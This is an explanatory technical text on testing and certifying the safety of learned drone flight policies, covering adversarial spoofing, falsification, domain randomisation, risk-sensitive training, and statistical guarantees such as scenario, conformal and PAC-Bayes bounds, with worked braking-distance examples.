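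Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025), in *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, started from one robust policy and exposed it to calculated perturbations that grew stronger in stages. At each stage, the training procedure kept the spread of the network's prediction errors close to that of the previous stage. A prediction error is the difference between the future reward the network expected and a revised estimate made one step later.

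The next test of the adapted policy used spoofing that shifted its position by a constant amount. The policy reached the goal within 500 steps in 99–100% of flights, compared with 20–24% for the best of the other robust methods. The ordinary policy did better than several of the robust ones, so their resistance to one kind of perturbation had not helped them against another. These figures count arrivals but not conflicts, and the group warns against using them as a measure of safety.

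The group did not train the policy on the constant shift but seems to have used it to choose the policy, so the shift was not a wholly unseen test. They compared versions from three stages by counting conflicts under a constant position shift, with eight obstacles, and kept the version with the most consistent results. The three versions had similar average numbers of conflicts, so this choice probably explains little of the gap between 99% and 24%.

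A second spoofing attack gradually moved the drone's perceived position away from the nearest obstacle, so the drone seemed to have more room than it did. Neither training nor the reported selection used this attack. Most policies still reached the goal, but the adapted policy earned the highest reward and needed up to 22% fewer steps than the best robust alternative. It also had the smallest gap between its perceived and actual clearance.

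This is some evidence that the robustness extends to a perturbation used in neither training nor selection. The evidence comes from one simulator, and the comparison for this attack does not include the number of conflicts. The group also leaves tests with independently trained copies of the policy to future work, so part of the advantage could be due to luck in training.

Panda and colleagues also derive a bound that, in simplified form, reads:

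| average reward under the new attack − average reward at the last training stage | ≤ C·δ + ε

Here δ measures how much the prediction errors under the new attack differ from those at the last stage, C is a constant, and ε accounts for the complexity of the policy and the limited number of training flights. If δ is small, the average reward cannot change much. But nobody can measure δ for an attack that has not happened, so the bound cannot certify a policy against unknown attacks. It also applies only to the average reward, so it does not rule out collisions.

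### Searching for a flight that fails

An attack on single images is meant to change the next command, and the drone may recover. Falsification is a search for conditions that make the flight as a whole violate a constraint. The engineer writes the constraint as a margin that is positive when the flight is safe and negative when it is not, like the overshoot margin above. An algorithm then repeatedly runs a flight, computes the margin and changes the conditions to try to lower it. Bernini and colleagues used their margins to grade networks on random targets, but a falsifier could use the same margins to search for the worst combination of targets and gusts.

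The drone that brakes 11.5 m from a wall shows the advantage over random trials. With delay τ and deceleration a, its margin in metres is

11.5 − 10τ − 50/a.

Suppose the delay can be anything from 0 to 0.16 s and the deceleration anything from 4.9 to 6 m/s², with all combinations equally likely. The drone then hits the wall in about 1.3% of cases, and there is a 27% chance that 100 random runs include no collisions. A falsifier that starts in the middle of the range soon finds that longer delays and weaker braking both reduce the margin. It follows this trend to a delay of 0.16 s and a deceleration of 4.9 m/s², where the margin is −0.3 m.

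The search is much harder for a learned policy. The policy's margin has no simple formula, so testing each guess requires a simulated flight. The margin can also rise and fall irregularly as conditions change, and the search may get stuck at a point where every small change makes the flight safer, even though other conditions would cause a crash.

The worst flight may be very unlikely, such as one with hurricane-force wind that lasts half a second. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure, which is the second of the three tasks that Corso and colleagues distinguish. It uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary that chooses a disturbance at every step. The adversary receives a reward if the drone fails and a penalty for each improbable disturbance. If gusts follow a bell curve, the penalty for a gust of w standard deviations is w²/2. One gust of four standard deviations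 therefore has a penalty of 8, while four gusts of one standard deviation have a total penalty of 2. If either would push the drone into a wall, the adversary learns to use the four mild gusts, which are about 400 times more probable (e⁶). Engineers can use the result to see which weakness is most likely to cause a failure in service.

### When the search finds nothing

A single failure disproves a claim that the simulated drone stays safe under every condition in a specified set, even if the failure depends on an error in the simulator and may not occur on the real drone. Anyone with the simulator can replay the flight to check the failure.

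Even a clever search that finds no failure does not rule out failures in untested conditions. For a guarantee, engineers also need a coverage argument, which is a reason why the results of their test flights also hold in those conditions.

Such an argument is easy to make for the braking drone. Within the stated ranges, the margin changes by 10 m for each second of delay and by at most 2.1 m for each m/s² of deceleration. A grid with steps of 0.01 s and 0.1 m/s² has 204 points, and every condition is within half a step of a grid point in both delay and deceleration. The margin under any condition is therefore at most about 0.16 m smaller than at the nearest grid point. If all 204 runs had margins above 0.16 m, the drone would stop in time under every condition in the ranges.

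This method becomes impossible when conditions change during the flight. If a gust can take just two values at each of 300 steps, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible flights, or about 10⁹⁰. The method also requires a limit on how quickly the margin can change. For a neural network in a closed loop, this limit is hard to calculate and often too loose to be useful.

Even an exhaustive search in a simulator can find only the failures that the simulator models. The Delft team's simulator did not model accelerometer overload, so no search in it could have found the crashes that began that way.

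## What randomised training does and does not guarantee

A falsifier looks for failures in a finished policy. Randomised training is meant to prevent them beforehand by exposing the policy to thousands of slightly different simulated drones. In Ferede and colleagues' real flights, only the networks trained this way could race. But training a policy across a range of conditions does not by itself guarantee that it is safe across that range.

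### A different drone in every episode

Let θ be the list of values that describe one simulated drone and its surroundings, such as its mass, its drag and the delay before it obeys a command. An engineer chooses a probability distribution over θ. At the start of each episode the simulator draws one θ and normally keeps it until the episode ends. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E_θ [ R(π, θ) ]

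where R(π, θ) is the average discounted reward that π earns on drone θ. This is the ordinary training objective with a second average on top, over drones.

In each round of training, the simulator draws new values for many drones, often thousands, and flies each one with the current network. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to improve average performance across the group.

Tayal (2026), in *MuJoCo-Drones-Gym*, recommends ranges for a 27-gram Crazyflie. The main ones are:

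| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Mass and inertia | ±20% |
| Thrust and torque at a given rotor speed | ±15% |
| Drag, ground effect and downwash | ±30% |
| Differences between motors | ±5% each |
| Motor lag | 5 to 50 ms |
| Delay before a command takes effect | 0 to 50 ms |
| Sensor delay | 0 to 20 ms |
| Wind | 0 to 1 m/s |
| Starting position | ±0.2 m |

The standard Crazyflie in this simulator can lift 2.25 times its weight. Randomising mass and thrust alone varies this from 1.6 times for a heavy drone with weak rotors to 3.2 times for a light one with strong rotors, and the same network has to fly both. Tayal advises engineers to always include motor lag and command delay, which are usually the largest effects missing from models of small quadrotors.

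### The argument from coverage

The case for safety runs like this. The simulator drew drones from the whole range, training taught the policy not to crash them, and the real drone lies within the range, so the policy will not crash the real drone. The argument depends on five premises:

- The real drone and its surroundings lie within the range.
- The objective favours a policy that never crashes over one that crashes rarely.
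- The training algorithm found such a policy.
- One policy can be safe on every drone in the range without knowing which one it is flying.
- On drones that the simulator never drew, the policy behaves much as it did on those it drew.

The braking drone shows what happens when only the premise about the objective fails. It flies at 10 m/s, brakes 11.5 m from the wall and needs 10τ + 50/a metres to stop. Suppose that the simulator draws the deceleration a evenly from 4.5 to 5.5 m/s² and the delay τ evenly from 0 to 0.04 s. The worst combination is the weakest braking with the longest delay, which needs

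10 × 0.04 + 50/4.5 = 11.51 metres,

about a centimetre more than the drone has.

The drone hits the wall only if the deceleration is below about 4.5045 m/s² and the delay is near its maximum (above 0.0389 s). On a plot of delay against deceleration, the combinations that cause a crash form a small triangle in one corner with an area of ½ × 0.0045 × 0.0011, while the whole range has an area of 1 × 0.04. The drone therefore crashes in about 6 of every 100,000 episodes, although the training range included that corner from the start.

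A penalty of 100 for each crash lowers the average reward by only about 0.006 per episode, so a tiny gain elsewhere can outweigh it. Suppose that the drone earns one point for every metre by which it delays braking. If it brakes m metres later than the safe distance of 11.51 m, it crashes with a probability of about 0.51m², for small m. Its average reward changes by

m − 100 × 0.51m²,

which is highest when m is about 0.01. The best braking point is therefore almost exactly 11.50 m. A perfect training algorithm would choose a policy that crashes in about 5 of 100,000 episodes, because that policy earns the most.

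Raising the penalty to 1,000 cuts the crash rate a hundredfold, to about 5 in 10 million. But in this example no finite penalty brings it to zero. Close to the safe distance, the risk grows with the square of m while the gain grows with m, so braking very slightly too late always gives a higher expected reward than braking in time.

### When the other premises fail

If the real drone can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs at least 12.5 m to stop and crashes every time, at 2.8 m/s or more. Training never penalised this failure because no simulated drone braked so weakly. Real drones can easily fall outside a range that looks reasonable. For example, Kaufmann and colleagues' quadrotor had a communication delay of 60 ms, which is longer than any command delay in Tayal's table.

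Training a neural network with reinforcement learning is also not guaranteed, in general, to find the best policy. Ferede and colleagues' general network crashed in 5.4% of its simulated flights on the 3-inch drone, so including that drone in the training range did not make the policy safe. Nobody knows whether a network of that size could have avoided all of those crashes.

Even a large number of training flights covers many parameters thinly. Sun and colleagues trained for 100 million steps, which at 30 steps a second would make about 330,000 ten-second episodes. With ten parameters, that is about as many points as a grid with three or four values per parameter. Random draws also rarely put every parameter near an extreme at once. If each of the ten values independently has a one in ten chance of falling in the worst tenth of its range, all ten will do so in one episode out of 10 billion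 on average.

The early episodes provide even less evidence than this count suggests, because the algorithm changed the weights after every round, so the finished network never flew the earlier drones. To find out how it behaves across the range, engineers have to test it again with its weights fixed.

### A higher average reward in GzDRL

Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026), in *GzDRL*, ran such a test on a simulated quadrotor that had to balance an upside-down pendulum. They trained some policies with the drone's mass, inertia and motor response times fixed. For others, the simulator multiplied these values by separate factors between 0.9 and 1.1, with new factors every ten episodes. They then tested both kinds of policy on 1,000 episodes with randomised values.

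| Training | Reward during training | Reward in the randomised test |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed values | 428 ± 139 | 440 ± 176 |
| Randomised values | 398 ± 130 | 643 ± 232 |

The policy trained with randomisation earned 46% more reward in the test, a gap of 200 points. With 1,000 test episodes, chance in testing cannot explain a gap that large, but chance in training may explain part of it. When Haridevan and colleagues trained a simpler hovering policy five times with different random seeds, the spread in final rewards was 7% of the mean. They do not say how many training runs they did for the pendulum, but a 46% gap is probably too large to be due to chance alone.

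The experiment is good evidence that randomisation improves average performance when the drone's values vary, but much weaker evidence about safety, because the group did not report how often the pendulum fell or the drone crashed. If the figures after the ± signs are standard deviations, a mean of 643 with a spread of 232 could come from a policy that scores 411 in half its episodes and 875 in the rest. It could also come from one that scores 727 in 88% of episodes and fails immediately, scoring zero, in the other 12%.

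The spread was also larger with randomisation, at 232 against 176, although slightly smaller relative to the mean. The higher mean therefore does not establish that the worst episodes improved. Haridevan and colleagues do not state the range for the test either. If it was the training range, as seems likely, the result does not extend to, for example, a drone that is 20% heavier. They also flew a real quadrotor, but with a different, path-following policy, so those flights did not test the benefit of randomisation.

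### Theorems for linear systems

Control theorists have proved more about randomised training in a simpler setting, where the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the command, plus random noise:

xₜ₊₁ = A(θ)xₜ + B(θ)uₜ + wₜ

Here x is the drone's deviation from its target state, u is the command, w is Gaussian noise, and the matrices A and B depend on the drone. The policy is uₜ = Kxₜ, where K is a fixed matrix of gains. The cost is the long-run average of a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared commands, and training minimises the average of this cost over drones. This linear model roughly describes a quadrotor near hover, but not one that is racing.

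In this setting the average protects against failure much better than it does for the braking drone. Take a system with a single state in which the policy multiplies the deviation by a + k at each step. With noise of variance 1, the deviation settles to a variance of

1 / (1 − (a + k)²).

The cost is about 5 when a + k is 0.9, 50 at 0.99 and 500 at 0.999. At 1 the system becomes unstable and the cost is infinite. A policy that leaves any share of the drones unstable, however small, therefore has an infinite average cost, and training rejects it. A crash penalty of 100 does not have this effect, because it caps the cost at 100 however badly the drone fails.

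A stable drone can still hit a wall. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so it eventually pushes the drone beyond any fixed distance from its target. None of the theorems below shows that a drone avoids obstacles.

In *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied how much data randomised training needs. Their method estimates the matrices A and B from N experiments on the real system, then randomises over a region around the estimate that contains the true system with high probability. They prove that the extra control cost relative to the best possible controller falls in proportion to 1/N. For large N, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

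The proof assumes that the real system is linear, that the controller can measure the whole state, and that N is large. Randomisation helped in Fujinami and colleagues' simulations when data was scarce and the region was wide, but they could not prove that it does. They could not rule out a controller that performs very badly near the true system and well elsewhere, which is the same weakness as in the braking example.

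Another theorem, from *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025), concerns the training algorithm. The simulator draws M systems once, and the algorithm repeatedly adjusts the gains to lower the average cost over them. The theorem shows that this finds the best gains for those M systems. As M grows, the average over the sample approaches the average over the whole distribution, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√M, so halving the error takes four times as many systems. If the range is narrow enough for the theorem to apply, the final controller also stabilises every system in it, including those the simulator never drew.

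That last result is a worst-case guarantee of stability, but the range has to be extremely narrow. The difference between the matrices of any two systems must be smaller than

1 / (500,000 × b × p^5.5)

where b is at least 1 and p, which measures the cost of the best controller, is at least the number of states. For a pendulum with two states, this allows a difference of at most about 4 parts in 100 million. The group's own experiment varied the mass and length of a simulated pendulum by 25% either way, which changes one entry of A by 0.05, more than a million times the limit. The algorithm still converged. Fujinami and colleagues found no case where it failed because the systems were too different, except when no single controller could stabilise them all. The condition is therefore probably much stricter than necessary, but without it there is no proof.

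In practice, engineers usually draw new drones throughout training instead of reusing the same M drones. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (Nguyen-Le and Matni, 2026) proves that this method also converges with high probability if each step averages over enough new systems. In the paper's simulations, it produced better controllers than a fixed set for the same amount of computing. The proof's limit on the range is looser but still tiny, at most about 3 parts in 10 million for a system with two states. The proof also requires a starting controller that already stabilises every system in the range.

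Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie (2026), in *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems*, give a faster algorithm that keeps every sampled system stable at each step of training. They assume that one gain matrix can stabilise all the systems. They prove the result by finding a safe step size for each of the M sampled systems and using the smallest. This works only because M is finite, so the result does not cover a system that lies between two sampled ones.

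### Training against the worst drone

If the average is the problem, an engineer can replace it with the minimum. Worst-case training, also called min-max training, looks for the policy that maximises

min R(π, θ) over every θ in a set Θ.

For the braking drone, the reward is lowest at a deceleration of 4.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.04 s. A drone with these values crashes if it brakes 11.50 m from the wall, so the best policy brakes just over 11.51 m from it. If the algorithm finds the true minimum, and the reward there is too high for a crash to have occurred, the policy is safe for every drone in Θ.

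For a neural network, finding the true minimum is as hard as the falsification problem. An algorithm that misses the worst drone trains the policy against the wrong one and proves nothing about the other drones. The policy must also suit the worst drone even when it flies a better one. The strongest drone in the range, with no delay, could wait until 9.1 m from the wall to brake, but it must brake at 11.51 m like the others. If the engineer extends the range down to a deceleration of 4 m/s², every drone must brake at 12.9 m.

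*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* compares the two approaches for linear systems. A worst-case controller helps most when data is scarce. In one example, the system's deviation is multiplied by 1.05 at each step without control, but the engineer estimates this factor as 1.01. A controller designed for the estimate reduces the factor by only 0.0424, so the deviation still grows by about 0.8% a step. A controller that allows for every value up to at least 1.05 stabilises the system.

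With plenty of data, worst-case control seems to do worse than randomised training. The group's bound for randomised training roughly adds up the errors due to each uncertain parameter, while the bound for worst-case control multiplies the largest error by the number of parameters. If one parameter contributes 10 units and nine others contribute 1 each, the total is 19 for randomised training and 100 for worst-case control. These are only upper bounds, so they do not prove that worst-case control is less efficient, but the group's simulations of a system with three states also suggest that it is.

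### Making rare crashes count for more

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst share α of episodes, is an objective between the average and the minimum. With α = 1%, the worst 1% of the braking drone's episodes include all of its crashes, so each crash counts 100 times as much as it does in the average, and the penalty of 100 contributes about 0.6 instead of 0.006. In the example with one point per metre of later braking, the policy that minimises CVaR would crash about once in 200 million episodes.

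Such a crash would hardly ever occur in training, so the algorithm could not tune the braking point so finely. It also learns only from the worst 1% of flights, so it needs roughly 100 times as many episodes to get the same number of useful ones. A low CVaR shows that crashes are rare under the training distribution, but the policy may still crash in the corner.

Fujinami and colleagues tried a smoother alternative, the entropic risk, in *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization*. For a cost C, it is

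(1/t) log E[ exp(tC) ]

where t sets how strongly high costs dominate. As t approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average, and as t grows, it approaches the worst case. For the braking drone, where C is 100 in a crash and 0 otherwise, the average is 0.006. The entropic risk is about 9 at t = 0.1 and about 90 at t = 1.

During training, this objective weights each sampled system in proportion to exp(tC), where C is the system's cost. If t is 1 and two systems have costs of 5 and 8, the second receives 95% of the weight. The group's algorithm converged to the best controller for this objective on a simulated pendulum, but they have no proof that it always does. A large t makes the result depend on a few extreme episodes, so it varies more between training runs.

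### Setting a limit on the crash rate

Constrained reinforcement learning separates safety from reward by maximising the average reward subject to a limit on the average cost, such as at most one crash in a million episodes. A common method adds a penalty λ for each crash. During training, λ rises while the policy crashes more often than the limit allows and falls when it crashes less often.

For the braking drone with one point per metre, a limit of one in a million leads to a penalty of about 700. The engineer does not have to guess this figure, which is an advantage over a fixed penalty. But the constraint still covers only the average over the training distribution, which the algorithm has to estimate from episodes. A batch of 10,000 episodes will almost certainly contain no crashes whether the true rate is one in a million or five in a million, so the algorithm has little information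 for adjusting λ. The theorems behind such methods usually assume that the algorithm solves each step almost exactly, which nobody can check for a large network.

### Policies that learn which drone they are flying

Sometimes no fixed response suits every drone in the range, however good the training. Suppose the braking drone must stop less than a metre from the wall to inspect it, without touching it. Stopping distances across the range vary from 9.1 to 11.5 m. If every drone brakes at full power from the same point, some will hit the wall or stop too far from it.

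Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give a simple case in which memory solves the problem. The system is

xₜ₊₁ = axₜ + uₜ

and a is either 1.1 or −1.1. A policy that sees only the current state applies u = kx, which changes the multiplier to a + k. To stabilise the first system, k must lie between −2.1 and −0.1. For the second, it must lie between 0.1 and 2.1. No value of k does both.

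A policy that remembers the previous state can use uₜ = −0.21xₜ₋₁. Starting from a deviation of 1, with no earlier deviation, the first system's next deviations are 1.1, 1.0, 0.87 and 0.75. The second system's have the same sizes but alternate in sign. In both, the deviation eventually shrinks by about 15% a step. The policy does not explicitly identify which system it controls, but the remembered state reflects how that system behaves.

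*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) models randomised training as a problem in which the dynamics are drawn at random at the start of each episode and hidden from the policy, so the best policy generally has to remember everything it has observed since. On a drone, a network with memory could compare its commands with the resulting motion and infer that the drone is heavy or slow to respond. The inspecting drone could measure its deceleration as it starts to brake, then brake more gently if it is slowing too quickly.

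Inference takes time, however, and the drone has to stay safe meanwhile. If it detects that its brakes are weak only after it starts braking at 11.5 m, it is too late to stop safely. It would have to test the brakes earlier, which slows it down, or begin with a command that is safe for every drone in the range. Memory also makes verification harder, because the closed loop's state now includes the network's memory.

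The 2026 theorem for linear policies with memory has the same kind of conditions as the earlier theorems. Training converges to the best policy for the sampled systems if these are similar enough and the starting policy stabilises them all. Fujinami and colleagues acknowledge that their similarity condition may exclude systems that a single policy could stabilise. They suggest lengthening the memory step by step until the policy performs well enough. The theorem does not cover neural networks, and it does not show that a policy identifies a new drone in time to avoid an obstacle.

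### Checking the whole range with a grid

All of these methods change how the policy trains. An engineer can also take a finished policy and test it at evenly spaced points across the range, as in the earlier grid of 204 runs for the braking drone. In general, let m(θ) be the safety margin of a whole flight with drone θ, positive if the flight is safe. Suppose that the margin changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two drones. This limit L is a Lipschitz constant. If every drone in the range is within a distance h of a grid point θᵢ, then

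m(θ) ≥ m(θᵢ) − Lh.

So if the margin at every grid point is larger than Lh, the policy is safe on every drone in the range. The argument from coverage lacks this step, which replaces the assumption that nearby drones behave alike with a numerical bound and checks each grid point separately instead of averaging.

For the braking drone with its new range, the coarsest grid has four runs, one at each corner, and finds the crash at 4.5 m/s² and 0.04 s. A thousand random runs would miss it with a probability of 94%. Corners are enough here because the margin always falls with weaker braking and longer delay. A neural network may not behave so regularly, so its grid has to cover the interior as well.

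The number of points grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Ten parameters with ten values each require 10¹⁰ flights. At 300 steps per flight, these would take about 15 months at the fastest rate that Haridevan and colleagues measured on their workstation, 78,600 simulated steps a second. That is feasible with many computers, but ten values may be far too few. Halving the spacing multiplies the number of flights by about 1,000, and one workstation would then need more than 1,200 years.

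The grid spacing also has to be small if L is large. L is hard to calculate for a network in a closed loop, so engineers may estimate it from the steepest change in the margin between neighbouring test flights. But the margin could change more sharply between points they did not test, so a grid that relies on an estimated L gives good evidence but not a proof. A proof needs an upper bound on L derived from the network and the physics.

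## Statistical guarantees from sampled trials

Random trials avoid the exponential growth of a grid because the number needed depends only on the maximum violation rate the engineer wants to demonstrate and the desired confidence. The resulting guarantee is probabilistic and holds for the distribution from which the trials were drawn.

### Flights without a crash

Suppose that a finished policy crashes in a share p of flights. If N flights are independent and their conditions come from the distribution that the drone will meet in service, the probability that none of them ends in a crash is (1 − p)^N. For 95% confidence, the engineer finds the value of p at which such a clean record would have a probability of only 5%:

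(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A policy with a crash rate above this limit would pass all N trials less than 5% of the time. The approximation is poor for very small N. After three clean flights, the number of flights most of Ferede and colleagues' networks made on each drone, the exact formula gives a limit of 63%.

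The drone that starts braking at 11.5 m, with randomised deceleration and delay, crashes in about 6 of 100,000 episodes. It passes 10,000 random trials without a crash about 53% of the time. The engineer can then claim only that the crash rate is below 3 in 10,000, about five times the actual rate. Claiming a rate below 6 in 100,000 would require 50,000 trials without a crash, which this drone would complete less than 5% of the time. To pass such a test reliably, a policy has to be much safer than the target, since even one with a tenth of the target crash rate fails about a quarter of the time.

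Trials that include a few crashes also give an upper limit on the crash rate, about 4.7/N for one crash in N flights and 6.3/N for two. The Delft team's most reliable racing network completed 38 of 43 flights, which would support a crash rate below about 23% if the flights were independent and equally likely to end in a crash. However, the team had several networks, and the best record among them may be partly due to luck.

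If a drone crashes at an average rate of r per hour, the probability of flying T hours without a crash is e^(−rT), so showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below r requires about 3/r hours without a crash. For a rate of one in a billion per hour, a figure familiar from airliner design, that is 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years for one drone and 34 years for 10,000 drones flying continuously. If engineers retrain the network during the test, they have to restart the count of hours.

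Simulation is faster. Haridevan and colleagues measured 78,600 simulation steps a second. At that speed, with 30 steps per second of flight, one workstation would need about 130 years, so a few hundred could finish within a year. But the failure rate would then apply only to the simulated drone.

Engineers can avoid most of these runs if they know roughly where the failures lie. They can use importance sampling, which draws dangerous conditions more often and corrects for this afterwards. All of the braking drone's crashes occur with a deceleration below 4.51 m/s² and a delay above 0.038 s, a region that contains one in 2,000 of the random drones. About 12.5% of the drones in that region crash, so 1,000 runs there produce about 125 crashes. Dividing the observed crash rate by 2,000 gives the overall rate to within about 8%. The method fails if the policy also crashes somewhere the engineers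 thought was safe, which is hard to rule out for a neural network. Marzari and colleagues list the probability of rare events over long flights as an open problem.

### Choosing a design from the same samples

The clean-trials bound requires a policy that was fixed before the trials. The scenario approach, a method from control theory, allows engineers to use the trials to choose the design as well. They draw N random conditions, called scenarios, and pick the cheapest design that satisfies the constraint in all of them. For the braking drone, the design is the braking distance D, and scenario i requires

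D ≥ 10τᵢ + 50/aᵢ.

The shortest acceptable D is the longest stopping distance among the N sampled drones.

Let V be the probability that a new condition, from the same distribution as the scenarios, violates the constraint under the chosen design. The theorem requires independent scenarios and a single best design. It also requires a convex problem, which means roughly that any blend of two acceptable designs is acceptable and costs no more than the same blend of their costs. If the design has d adjustable numbers, then

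P(V > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed over i from 0 to d − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios from N. For one adjustable number, the right-hand side is (1 − ε)^N, exactly as for clean trials. A braking distance chosen from 10,000 scenarios therefore has a violation rate below 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. With ten adjustable numbers, the limit rises to about 16 in 10,000.

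The theorem holds because at most d scenarios determine the best design. For the braking drone, only the scenario with the longest stopping distance determines D. Removing any of the others leaves D unchanged, so in effect they test a design that did not depend on them.

The theorem requires a convex problem, and training a neural network is not one. Even if the theorem applied, d would be the number of weights, so a small network with 2,788 weights would need about 2.9 million scenarios to support a violation rate of one in 1,000. Later versions of the theory do not require convexity. They use a count, made after the optimisation, of the scenarios that determined the design, but for a trained network this count may be hard to find or close to N.

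The approach is more useful when the network is already fixed. Suppose an engineer flies the drone in 1,000 conditions drawn at random from some distribution and records how close it comes to an obstacle each time. If the smallest distance is 0.4 m, then with 95% confidence, at most 0.3% of further flights under conditions from the same distribution will come closer than that. The claimed distance is the only adjustable number in this case.

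### A margin from recorded errors

Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a limit on the next one. Suppose software predicts the drone's position over the next few seconds, and the route planner must leave room for prediction errors. The engineer makes n calibration flights and records the largest prediction error in each. For a limit that holds with probability 1 − α, the engineer sorts these errors and takes the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. With 99 flights and α = 5%, the limit is the 95th smallest error.

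By symmetry, if the next flight comes from the same distribution as the calibration flights, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, in which case it cannot exceed the 95th-lowest calibration error. If that calibration error is 0.5 m and the planned route stays more than 0.5 m from every obstacle, the drone has at least a 95% chance of avoiding them all.

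This argument needs no model of the drone. The flights need only be exchangeable, meaning that any order of the results is equally likely. Successive moments of one flight are not exchangeable because errors build up, so each flight contributes only one number. A battery that ages from flight to flight also breaks the assumption.

Changing the margin, for example from 0.3 m during calibration to 0.5 m in flight, can also change the errors, because the drone takes different routes. It is safer to choose the margin first, fly with it, and check that the 95th error is smaller than the margin.

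The 95% is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. With 99 flights, about one set in 20 goes so well by chance that the true probability is below 91%. Stricter limits need more data. A 99.9% limit needs at least 999 flights, and a limit exceeded only once in a million flights needs at least 999,999, so conformal prediction does not solve the problem of rare crashes.

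### PAC-Bayes bounds for new environments

If engineers try K policies on the same N environments and keep one that never fails, a bad policy has up to K chances to pass by luck. The limit of 3/N then becomes (3 + ln K)/N, or 7.6/N for 100 policies. A network's weights can take so many values that ln K makes this limit too large to be useful. PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct") bounds replace ln K with a measure of how far training moved the policy from its starting point.

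Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, applied these bounds to robots. An environment, in their terms, is everything outside the robot that affects the flight, such as the obstacles and the wind. The method has three steps:

1. Before seeing any training environments, the engineer chooses a probability distribution P₀ over policies, called the prior.
2. The engineer collects N environments, drawn independently from an unknown distribution.
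3. Training produces a new distribution P over policies, and the robot draws a policy from P for each flight.

Each flight has a cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training environments,

C(P) ≤ Ĉ(P) + √( [KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)] / 2N ).

Here Ĉ(P) is the average cost in the training environments, and C(P) is the expected cost in new environments from the same distribution. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much P differs from P₀. It is zero if the two are equal, and ln K if training selects one of K policies that were equally likely under P₀.

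With 1,000 environments and δ = 1%, the square root adds 8.2 percentage points for a choice among 100 policies. The tighter form that Majumdar and colleagues use for their final figures would give a limit of 1.3% with a perfect training record. By comparison, 1,000 trials without a failure support a limit of about 0.5% at the same confidence if the policy was fixed in advance. PAC-Bayes has the advantage of using the same environments for training and for the guarantee.

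Majumdar and colleagues tested the method on a Parrot Swing, a 75-gram drone with four rotors and wings, which flew among cylinders at 2 m/s for five seconds. Its policy steered by a weighted sum of inverse distances to obstacles instead of using a neural network. Training assigned probabilities to 100 candidate sets of weights. The drone had no obstacle sensor, so a computer on the ground calculated what a depth sensor would have measured. Using 1,000 simulated environments, the group guaranteed a success rate of at least 88.6% with 99% confidence. The real drone succeeded in 18 of 20 flights.

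The real flights are consistent with the guarantee but are too few to confirm it, since two failures in 20 flights are compatible with a success rate as low as 72%. The theorem covers only new environments in the simulator.

In the same study, training on more environments tightened the bound on a simulated ground vehicle's collision rate. With 100 environments, the bound was 17.8% and the estimated true rate was 8.7%. With 10,000, the bound was 9.6% and the estimated rate was 8.3%. Replacing 50 candidate policies with ten freely adjustable weights added flexibility but loosened the bound. With 100 environments, this change lowered the estimated collision rate to 7.5% but raised the bound to 22.4%.

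Veer and Majumdar (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Vision-Based Planning using Motion Primitives*, extended the method to a neural network that guides a simulated quadrotor through a tunnel of cylinders. The network reads a depth image and picks one of 25 precomputed short trajectories. Veer and Majumdar first trained the prior on a separate set of environments, because an uninformed prior can make the bound for a deep network meaningless. The table gives their 99% confidence bounds and the cost they estimated from 5,000 new environments.

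| Environments used for the bound | Bound on expected cost | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26.02% | 18.34% |
| 2,000 | 22.99% | 18.42% |
| 4,000 | 21.55% | 18.43% |

Veer and Majumdar interpret the last row as a guarantee that the drone gets through 78.45% of unseen courses on average. The cost is the share of the 12-second flight that remains when the drone hits an obstacle, so a drone that crashed after 11 seconds in every flight would have a cost of only 8%. The bound therefore limits how much of the course the drone misses, but it puts no useful limit on how often the drone collides. The estimated cost implies a collision in at least 18% of flights, since no collision can have a cost above 100%.

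Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, can be applied directly to the results from the 5,000 test environments. It puts the expected cost below about 20.6% with 99% confidence, slightly better than the PAC-Bayes figure. Fresh tests are therefore at least as good when simulated environments are easy to generate. PAC-Bayes is more attractive when environments are scarce, as with scans of real buildings.

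Drawing a new policy for every flight is awkward for a product that should behave predictably. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) uses a version that covers a single network, drawn once from P and then kept. This version gives a looser bound. With 1,000 environments and 99% confidence, the square root adds at least 10 percentage points, compared with 6.6 in Majumdar and colleagues' version.

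### When conditions change after the trials

All of these guarantees lapse if the drone later flies under a different distribution. Farid and colleagues detect such changes by checking whether the drone's performance violates the guaranteed bound. Suppose a policy is certified to crash in at most 10% of flights, but it crashes in three of its first five flights in service. If conditions had stayed the same, the probability of at least three crashes would be below 1%, so conditions have probably become harder. The detector ignores changes that do not worsen performance, such as new colours on the walls. Farid and colleagues tested it on a real drone with wind and different obstacle densities, and report that a handful of trials is enough to detect a change. If performance is measured only by crashes, the drone has to crash before the detector can respond. Measuring the drone's closest distance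 to an obstacle can give an earlier warning.

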